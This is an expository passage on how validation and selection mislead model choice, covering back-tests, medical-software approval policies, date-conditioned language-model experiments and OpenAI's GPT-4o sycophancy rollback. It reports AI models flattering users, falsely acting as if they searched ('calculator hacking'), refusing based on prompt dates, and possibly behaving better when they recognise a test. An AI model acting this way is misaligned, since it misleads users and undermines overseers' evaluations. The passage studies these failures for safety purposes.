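Suppose 100 candidates are equally good. Each validation score is the true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that one error is below a value $z$ is $\Phi(z)$, so the chance that all 100 are below it is $\Phi(z)^{100}$. This equals one half when $\Phi(z)$ is about 0.9931, which means that $z$ is about 2.46. Half the time, then, the winner's score is too high by more than 2.46 standard deviations. The average is slightly larger, because the winning error is occasionally very big. For $N$ candidates, with $\varphi$ as the normal density, it is

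$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

This comes to 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Suppose the incumbent's true log loss is 1.070 and a team trains 100 challengers that all have a true log loss of 1.075. If the validation errors have a standard deviation of 0.004, the best-scoring challenger will have a validation loss of about 1.075 − 2.51 × 0.004 = 1.065. It will seem to beat the incumbent by 0.005, even though its true loss is higher by the same amount.

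Choosing among many candidates can still help, because real challengers differ in quality. If their true losses also vary with a standard deviation of 0.004, the winner will have a validation loss of about 1.061 and a true loss of about 1.068. Installing it would be right, but the loss would fall by 0.002 rather than the 0.009 measured in validation.

Candidates also tend to share much of their error, because the same validation cases are easy or hard for all of them. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, only the unshared part can separate them, and the winner's average advantage shrinks to $2.51\sqrt{1-\rho}$ standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.9, the advantage is 0.79 standard deviations. The best of the 100 equally good challengers would then score about 1.072 on average and would usually lose to the incumbent. Early stopping chooses among successive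 epochs, whose errors are correlated in this way, so picking the best of 50 epochs inflates the score much less than picking the best of 50 unrelated models.

Drift can add to the effect of selection. Suppose later data raise the incumbent's loss by 0.003 and the winning challenger's by 0.008. With independent errors, the challenger that led by 0.005 on validation will trail by 0.010. Selection accounts for 0.010 of that reversal and drift for the other 0.005. Testing on fresh cases from the validation period would reveal only the part due to selection. The two effects can also be related, since a candidate may win because the validation period happened to suit it, as 2018 suited one of the malware detectors.

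### Reusing a validation set

A team that reuses the same validation set after every change can accumulate false gains much faster. Suppose it tries 100 useless changes in turn, each of which shifts the validation loss at random with a standard deviation of 0.001, and keeps those that lower it. About half will lower it, by 0.0008 on average, so the loss falls by about 0.04 with no real improvement. If the team had tested the changes separately and kept only the best, the false gain would have been about 0.0025.

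The example is exaggerated because it assumes that the effects of the changes are independent and add up. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, models ranked almost the same as before, despite years of work on the original benchmark. But when real differences are as small as in the crypto forecasts, even a false gain of 0.0025 could determine whether a model is replaced.

The usual remedy is to score the final choice once on an unused test set. If the team dislikes the result and chooses another model, the test set has become a second validation set.

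### Back-tests of useless strategies

Traders face this problem when they run a strategy on past prices to see how it would have done, which they call a back-test. They often summarize the result by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over five years its measured annual ratio has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. The best of several independent useless strategies will therefore look like this on average:

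| Strategies tried | Standard deviations above zero | Sharpe ratio of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that fairly few attempts are enough to produce an impressive back-test. It adds that analysts and academics rarely report how many attempts they made, so an investor who sees a ratio of 1.1 can't tell whether it came from one attempt or a hundred.

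### The Quantopian algorithms

Quantopian ran a website where people wrote and back-tested trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the back-tests of 888 of these algorithms with their performance on at least six months of market data from after each algorithm was developed.

The trading algorithms' back-test Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in their later Sharpe ratios, a correlation below 0.16. Having the best back-test was therefore very weak evidence that an algorithm would do well later.

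Part of this weakness comes from noise in the later data. Over six months, chance alone gives the measured annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. So the low figure doesn't show that the back-tests contained almost no information about skill.

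The stronger evidence of overfitting is that algorithms their developers had back-tested more later fell further short of their back-test performance. The winner's curse predicts this, whereas a general change in the market would have hurt lightly tested algorithms too. But the comparison is observational, and people who run many back-tests may also build more complicated strategies, which could fail for other reasons.

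Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict later Sharpe ratios from many features of the back-test, including volatility. On algorithms held out from training, these models explained 17% of the variation. The back-tests therefore contained useful information, though the back-test Sharpe ratio was a poor summary of it. But the held-out algorithms probably traded through many of the same months as the ones used for training. A model could have learned which kinds of strategy suited those months, which might not help it predict results for the next year.

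Professionals' strategies have also performed worse live than in back-tests. Alpha Architect (2018) summarizes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted, in which the median strategy's performance fell by 73% between the back-test and live periods. Banks have little reason to promote a strategy with a poor back-test, so selection alone would produce some of that fall. Guecioueur (2023) found that the later Sharpe ratios of investors who used machine learning on a trading platform varied widely, even among those who used identical information.

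### Estimating the chance of overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) argues that an ordinary held-out period is unreliable for investment back-tests, and proposes a way to test the selection process itself. An analyst keeps the results of every strategy tried, divides the history into, say, 16 blocks, and chooses eight of them. The analyst finds the strategy that did best on those eight blocks and checks its rank on the other eight, then repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of these choices in which the best strategy on the chosen blocks ranks below the median on the others.

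This gives a team a warning before any forward data arrive. But if all the strategies are equally good, the winner on one half is equally likely to land above or below the median on the other, so the estimate will be around 50% whether they are all excellent or all useless. Because each half mixes early and late blocks from the same history, the method can detect a winner that was lucky within that history, but not one that will fail because the market changes afterwards.

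### Bio-creep in medical software

A trader usually chooses among many candidates at once, whereas a manufacturer of medical software may propose updates one at a time over several years. Each proposal is another chance for a worse model to pass. If a test wrongly passes an unacceptable update 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 such updates passes is 64%.

Quality can decline even if every test gives the right answer, because regulators often allow a small loss on one measure in return for a gain on another. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, using sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither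 by more than 5 percentage points.

Suppose the first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates alternating this way, both are 5 points lower. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Unlike the crypto refits, the models don't need to inherit weights for this to happen, because the decline comes from comparing each version with a slightly worse predecessor.

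### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared six policies. One never updates the software, and another approves every update. Two others, Baseline and Reset, use an ordinary test with a 5% error rate. Baseline compares each update with the original version, and Reset compares it with the version currently in use.

The last two policies limit errors over a whole series of tests. The first, BAC, compares an update with every version approved so far. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any of those versions. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of 15 time steps. The limit in these simulations is 0.2. Each new test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test has left the window.

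The second, BABR, limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements. A manufacturer earns more allowance by showing that a new version is better than the last proven improvement, without being worse on either measure. This suits a regulator who will accept an occasional decline if the software is getting better overall.

The table shows sensitivity under each policy in three of the simulations. The first two result columns give the final sensitivity, and the last gives the average over the whole run.

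| Policy | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that improve, then alternate | Retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The steadily worse proposals followed the pattern in the example above. Reset approved about nine of them over 200 time steps and lost roughly 7 points on both measures. BAC and BABR each approved about one and made no bad approvals, but they still lost around a point because the first drop in performance was within the tolerance.

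In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. Baseline did badly because, once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original. It approved about 42 updates. Reset did best here, so neither simple policy is safer in general.

In the third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset, and nearly every update was an improvement. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the cautious ones took longer to reach it. Approving every update gave an average sensitivity almost 10 percentage points higher than BAC did.

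Feng and colleagues ran each simulation only 50 times and designed some of them to make the policies fail. The results show that bio-creep can happen under plausible rules, but not how often real medical software declines this way.

### When the best model changes with the season

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by making each model's performance rise and fall in a wave. The proposed model was always worse than the approved one on average. When the waves moved together, the proposed model was also worse at every moment, and BAC approved about one update in 50 runs. When the waves were half a cycle apart, the proposed model was better at times, and BAC approved an average of 0.82 updates per run.

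Those updates lowered average sensitivity to 68.7%, from 71.2% with no updates. The difference was 14 points at the end of the simulation, but that figure depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. BAC tests a proposal only on data that arrive after the manufacturer submits it, but this forward evidence also failed, because the proposal passed the test in a season when it performed well and took effect in a season when it performed badly.

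Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the models' relative performance is fairly stable before using either policy. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for the harder case, in which data change over time. Even with stable data, Feng and colleagues found no policy could limit errors indefinitely without holding back many useful updates. They suggest experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

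### Planned updates under current US guidance

A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers seek advance approval for future updates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by submitting a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can install the updates it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance is not binding and that the changes must stay within the device's intended use. An authorized plan constrains manufacturers more than the guidance does, because significant changes that depart from the plan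 will probably need a new application.

The December 2024 text of the guidance says that the manufacturer should set acceptance criteria in advance and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. It also says that an update should not be installed if it fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve.

Using both comparisons combines Baseline with Reset, which limits bio-creep but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose the original software has a sensitivity of 80%, a good update raises it to 90%, and the plan allows a loss of up to 5 points in each comparison. Four further updates could take it to 86%, 82%, 78% and 75%, with none more than 5 points below its predecessor or the original. Comparing each update with the best earlier version would stop the decline at 85%. The FDA comes close to this in an appendix, where it asks how the manufacturer will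 show equal or better performance than "previously validated versions, including the original version". It leaves the margin and the statistical test to the plan.

In the 2024 text, the FDA also wants test data kept away from the people developing the model, and asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much from the results. It calls the data used to compare candidate models "tuning data" and avoids the word "validation" for them.

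The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep their datasets relevant as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. It also asks how they will monitor performance after an update and whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. But manufacturers may propose to test on existing or newly collected data, so an update could meet an authorized plan's criteria without a forward trial.

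Regulators are still working on these rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also completed a document on how other countries' regulators could adopt change control plans.

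## Language models trained on dated prompts: behaviours that differ only on later data

Collecting more validation cases reduces the role of luck in choosing a model, but it can't distinguish two models that give the same answers on every case that exists so far and differ only on later ones. Such models tie on any validation set, however large, and only their forward losses differ.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The model a team gets may then depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed. It may be a good model or a bad one, and the validation score won't show which. With the waterbird pictures, by contrast, relying on the background raised the validation score,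 so validation favoured the wrong model.

### Two epidemics that start the same way

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. In a population of $N$ people, $S$ can still catch the disease and $I$ are infected. The disease spreads at a rate $\beta$, and people stay infectious for $D$ days on average. The number infected changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

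At first almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ fit that rate equally well. The largest share of the population infected at once is $1 - (1 + \ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, which is 30% in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

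D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to the early part of an epidemic and varied only the starting guess for $D$. The fitted models matched the early data equally well, but some predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Holding back some of the early weeks for validation would hardly have helped, because the curves separate clearly only when people who can still catch the disease become scarce. Outside information does help. For example, measuring how long patients stay infectious fixes $D$, and the growth rate then gives $\beta$.

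Large networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

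### A language model with three cutoff years

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose behaviour depends on the year in the prompt. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt begins with a line giving a year from 2024 to 2027. The year doesn't affect the correct answer, so a model that can answer a question labelled 2026 is also capable of answering it when it is labelled 2027.

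The researchers wrote example responses for three policies. A policy here is a rule for responding to any prompt.

| Policy | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff-2024 | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Cutoff-2025 | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Cutoff-2026 | answers | answers | answers | refuses |

Every response starts with the name of its policy, which shows the researchers which policy the model is following.

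They first fine-tuned the model on 6,753 examples, of which 80% followed Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026. These percentages count examples by policy, whatever the year of the question, and many of the Cutoff-2024 examples would be refusals of questions with later dates. They then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model answered questions and training made the correct responses more likely. The first round used only questions labelled 2025, and the second only questions labelled 2026. The reward depended on the answer, not on the policy's name.

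| Stage just completed | Most common policy | Its share of responses | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Cutoff-2024 | 78% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on 2025 | Cutoff-2025 | 81% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on 2026 | Cutoff-2026 | 96% | 0% |

After each round of training, accuracy rose on new questions labelled with that round's year. A developer who validated on the newest year would have seen an improvement both times, while accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

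The zero is unsurprising because none of the three policies answers questions from 2027. The first round of reinforcement learning is more informative because the mixture already contained a policy that would have worked the following year.

### How training chose between equally good policies

Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 both answer questions labelled 2025, so they earn the same reward in the first round. Training nevertheless left the model following Cutoff-2025 most of the time. Barzdukas and colleagues explain this kind of result with a simplified model in which the policies themselves never change and training adjusts only their weights. Policy $i$ has a weight $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$ and an average reward $r_i$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Gradient ascent then changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

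$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

A policy gains weight if it earns more than the average reward, and it gains weight faster if it is already common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps rising.

Suppose Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 start with weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, and earn rewards of 0, 1 and 1 on 2025 questions. By the time Cutoff-2024 has fallen to 2%, Cutoff-2025 has about 95% and Cutoff-2026 about 3%. The ratio of Cutoff-2025's weight to Cutoff-2026's has risen from 3 to about 28, although both earned the same reward throughout. If their starting weights had been swapped, Cutoff-2026 would have ended up with the 95%, and training on 2025 questions would also have prepared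 the model for 2026. Barzdukas and colleagues did not run that version.

The second round could still bring back Cutoff-2026 because even a rare policy produces some responses. Each training step used 32 prompts with eight responses each, so a policy with a 3% share would produce about eight of the 256 responses. Cutoff-2026 was the only policy that earned a reward on 2026 questions.

### Why the newest data don't settle the next year

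Suppose that at the end of 2026 a team has two candidate models. One follows Cutoff-2026, and the other ignores the year and always answers. Both get 60% of the questions labelled 2024 to 2026 right, so their validation scores are equal. In 2027 the first will get 0% right and the second 60%. In the gap identity, the second model's whole forward advantage comes from the difference in gaps.

Each year's validation data can rule out only the policies that fail by that year. Adding the 2026 questions ruled out Cutoff-2025, and adding the 2027 questions a year later will rule out Cutoff-2026. A policy that stops answering in 2028 will still tie with one that never stops. Using a larger validation set, or taking it from the last week before release, doesn't change this.

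Training on the newest data leaves the same ambiguity. The two candidates respond identically to every training prompt, so they earn the same reward. Ordinary networks often apply what they learn from 2026 prompts to 2027 prompts, and most developers rely on this. But the training data don't guarantee this, and whether it happens depends on the network and its earlier training.

Barzdukas and colleagues designed the experiment with Vivek Hebbar's safety proposal of "online training" in mind, which means frequently updating a model on recent tasks from real use. They worried that a model might behave well on any task that could be part of its training and pursue other goals on later ones. Regular updates might then only postpone the misbehaviour. The experiment shows the same outward pattern in a model with no such plan.

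### A validation gain that ruins later performance

Neither round of reinforcement learning made the model worse on 2027, because its accuracy there was already zero. A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how a replacement could do harm. It has two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model followed each policy about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, and repeated the test with three other starting models:

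| Starting model | Accuracy on A, before and after | Accuracy on B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0%, 63.0% | 40.4%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3%, 79.1% | 38.5%, 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4%, 65.0% | 34.5%, 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4%, 91.8% | 44.3%, 0% |

If A marked prompts from before a release and B marked prompts from after it, validation would show gains of 23 to 45 points, but the new model would answer nothing correctly in use. The old model would still get about 40% right. The largest model gained the most on A and also got nothing right on B.

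The effect doesn't require an explicit label. In one variant, the researchers removed the labels and used science questions and reading-comprehension questions as the two groups. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17.2% to 34.3%, while accuracy on science fell from 36.5% to zero. In another variant, the researchers kept the labels, but the policies had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Training on B raised accuracy on B from 38% to 87% and lowered accuracy on A from 55% to 11%.

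These variants make the result less dependent on any one artificial feature. But the researchers still built the policies into the models each time, and they found it hard to remove several artificial features at once.

### Testing with a future date

None of the experiments includes a condition that prevents the failure. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest giving models less information about the date in their prompts. Removing the year would stop a policy from using it, but they did not test how their model behaves without the year. Many users also need a model that knows the date.

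A developer could instead test the model before release on existing questions relabelled with next year's date. This would have exposed the failure in the dated experiment, because the researchers measured accuracy on 2027 the same way. It worked there because the date label was the only difference between the years. Real prompts from 2027 will also mention events, products and software versions that nobody can include in a 2026 test.

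Changing the stated date may not change everything in a model that depends on the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked it directly, and they checked which verb it expected after phrases such as "In 2022 there", where a past-tense verb implies that the year is over. They then stated a different year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. For 94.6% of 351 target years, a small model fine-tuned with a dated system prompt gave the new year when asked, but its verbs matched the new year for only 1.7%.

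Among the newer models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the best result for verbs was 53.3%, from a model that stated the year correctly every time. They did not test whether refusals or other important behaviour follow the year implied by the verbs. If any such behaviour does, a test that changes only the stated date could miss it.

### What would show how often this happens

The experiment with dated prompts shows that a model can improve on each new year of data and still fail on the next. It can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers deliberately trained the policies into the model and marked every prompt with a year.

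The most direct evidence would come from testing many models that nobody had deliberately trained to behave differently on later dates. Researchers would ask each model the same questions with different dates in the prompt, and look for a change in behaviour near the date its training data ends. The questions should have answers that don't change, such as school science, because any model knows less about recent events. If 60 independently trained models showed no such change, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such models have it. Released models often share data and methods, so 60 of them would provide weaker evidence. Changes in released chatbots, such as those after ChatGPT updates, would count only if the same version behaved differently on later dates.

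Published test results are little help so far, because researchers rarely record the date given to the model. Some models' chat templates, which format each prompt, insert the current date automatically. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined 16 papers that used such models. Ten reported the setting that controls response randomness, but none reported the date in the prompts.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that models can show date-dependent behaviour that no experimenter built in. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Jeff Kaufman describes using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in February 2026. In its written reasoning, the model often treated news from that year as fiction or as part of a test, and in one case it cited the date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so checking only the answers would have missed this. These examples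 come from one user and don't show how often the behaviour occurs.

To see how much the outcome varies, a team could repeat the same training with different seeds, confirm that the copies tie on validation, and then compare them on later data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency (2025)* trained five copies of each of several language models with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the copies' scores on a test of harmful responses ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The test didn't measure behaviour on later data, but the range suggests that a single training run is weak evidence of what a procedure usually produces.

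It would also help to know which of several tied policies training tends to favour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then made them choose between two objects in new mazes. Training had not determined these choices, but the object's shape usually mattered more than its colour, and preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal. If language models are similar, date-dependent behaviour should be more common in models whose earlier training made the date a useful cue.

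## ChatGPT updates: a release that passed its tests, and forecasts from replayed conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. The update had done well in OpenAI's release tests, but none of them measured flattery. This fault would have shown up in conversations people were already having, unlike the failures of the language models with cutoff years, which appeared only on later dates. OpenAI has since developed a way to forecast a new model's behaviour by replaying past conversations, which solves part of the problem.

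### The April 2025 release

The model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default at the time. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one update. This update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

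One of them added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the weighted mix of reward signals that OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

OpenAI then evaluated the combined model on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas including maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new model and compared ratings and usage. These users seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had made many candidates and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred the responses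 of one candidate, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back every day.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI said they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the favourable metrics, and later called this the wrong decision.

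The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A test that only checked whether HH was much worse than GG would have treated GG's sycophancy as normal. Medical software can decline in the same way when each version only has to match the last.

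### Why users' approval was a poor test

The A/B test had the advantage of using real people and current conversations. But it measured the model partly by users' ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. If people rate flattery highly, training will produce more of it, and the flattery will also improve the model's test results.

Choosing the best of several candidates makes this worse. Suppose a candidate's approval score is the sum of its helpfulness and its flattery, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across candidates. On average, half of the winner's lead in approval will then come from flattery. Testing on more users would measure approval more precisely but wouldn't change that share.

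Another problem is that a user can give a flattering reply a thumbs-up within seconds but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad. This resembles the label delay in lending, except that OpenAI was not collecting the later outcome. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

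### A missing measurement and a change in use

OpenAI gives two explanations that are easy to confuse. The first is that its release tests did not measure sycophancy. The second, and the only one that describes a temporal shift, is that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than OpenAI had seen even a year earlier.

The main documented failure was the missing measurement, and temporal shift was at most a contributor. The A/B test used live conversations, and the mix of requests probably changed little between the test and the release. The chatbot also flattered users about more than personal matters. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

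A test can favour the worse model even when the test data and the live data are identical. In an invented example, the incumbent has a loss of 0.50 from wrong answers and 0.10 from flattery, while the challenger has 0.47 and 0.20. A test of the answers alone favours the challenger by 0.03, though it is worse overall by 0.07. To fix this, the team needs to test for flattery on the data it already has. Waiting for later data would not help unless somebody measured flattery there too.

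People's use of ChatGPT did change. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, according to Gizmodo's report on OpenAI's research. Most of those messages were not about personal advice. A United Nations University summary of research on ChatGPT's use puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. But 1.9% of more than 2.5 billion messages a day is over 47 million. Growth in the use of ChatGPT for personal advice probably made a sycophantic model more harmful, and it may explain why OpenAI's tests had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT.

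Anthropic, a rival company, had already developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that the company's new main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The test on stored prompts had therefore roughly predicted the fall in live use, and a similar test might well have revealed HH's sycophancy. The fixed test alone would have been weaker evidence, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5.

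OpenAI also promised to consider blocking a release over the model's personality or other behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. In October 2025, it added an evaluation for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Such tests cover only behaviours that someone has already thought of.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's newer method, deployment simulation, uses ordinary conversations instead of prompts written for a particular test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They start with recent conversations between users and the incumbent, using software to remove identifying details. They then pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to that point, which they call the prefix. The candidate model writes the next reply.

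An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before. Graders then check every reply for each kind on the list. Each grader is another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with instructions describing one behaviour. If a grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast for that behaviour is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

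The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of the earlier models GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those.

The list had 20 behaviours, including hateful content, made-up facts and false claims about using tools. It did not include sycophancy, although two entries, reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional reliance, overlap with sycophancy. If OpenAI had replayed conversations with HH in April 2025, many of the replies would probably have been flattering, but a grader for hateful content would not have flagged them. Only the audit could have caught a behaviour missing from the list.

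The evidence for the audit is one retrospective case, in which it would have found a new problem in GPT-5.1 before release. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues consider this limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

Another advantage of replay over written tests is that models rarely recognize it as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones. For traditional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could look safe in those evaluations and behave worse in use.

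### Forecasting the direction of change

A team deciding whether to replace a model mainly wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after the release. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

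Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. In those cases it found no extremist content from any of the models, so it couldn't predict a direction, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without the ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The researchers also made nine of the 13 forecasts in hindsight. The simulation still looks better, but the evidence is weaker than the success rates of 92% and 54% suggest.

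The simulation's one wrong forecast is the kind of error that leads to an unsafe replacement. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the simulated rate of forbidden sexual content fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. A team using the simulation to compare the models on this behaviour alone would have chosen the worse one.

The method can get a comparison right even when the rates are wrong. For harassment, the simulated rates for the same two models were 34.2 and 29.2, about half the real rates of 70.4 and 56.0. But the simulated fall of 15% was close to the real fall of 20%, because both simulated rates were too low by a similar factor. The errors cancel as they do in the gap identity, but in a ratio rather than a difference.

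### Rates and the "no change" forecast

Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a forecast that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. They scored both forecasts by log loss, treating each reply as one case. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it did not beat the "no change" forecast overall (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better).

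These are five of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real ("no change" forecast) | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
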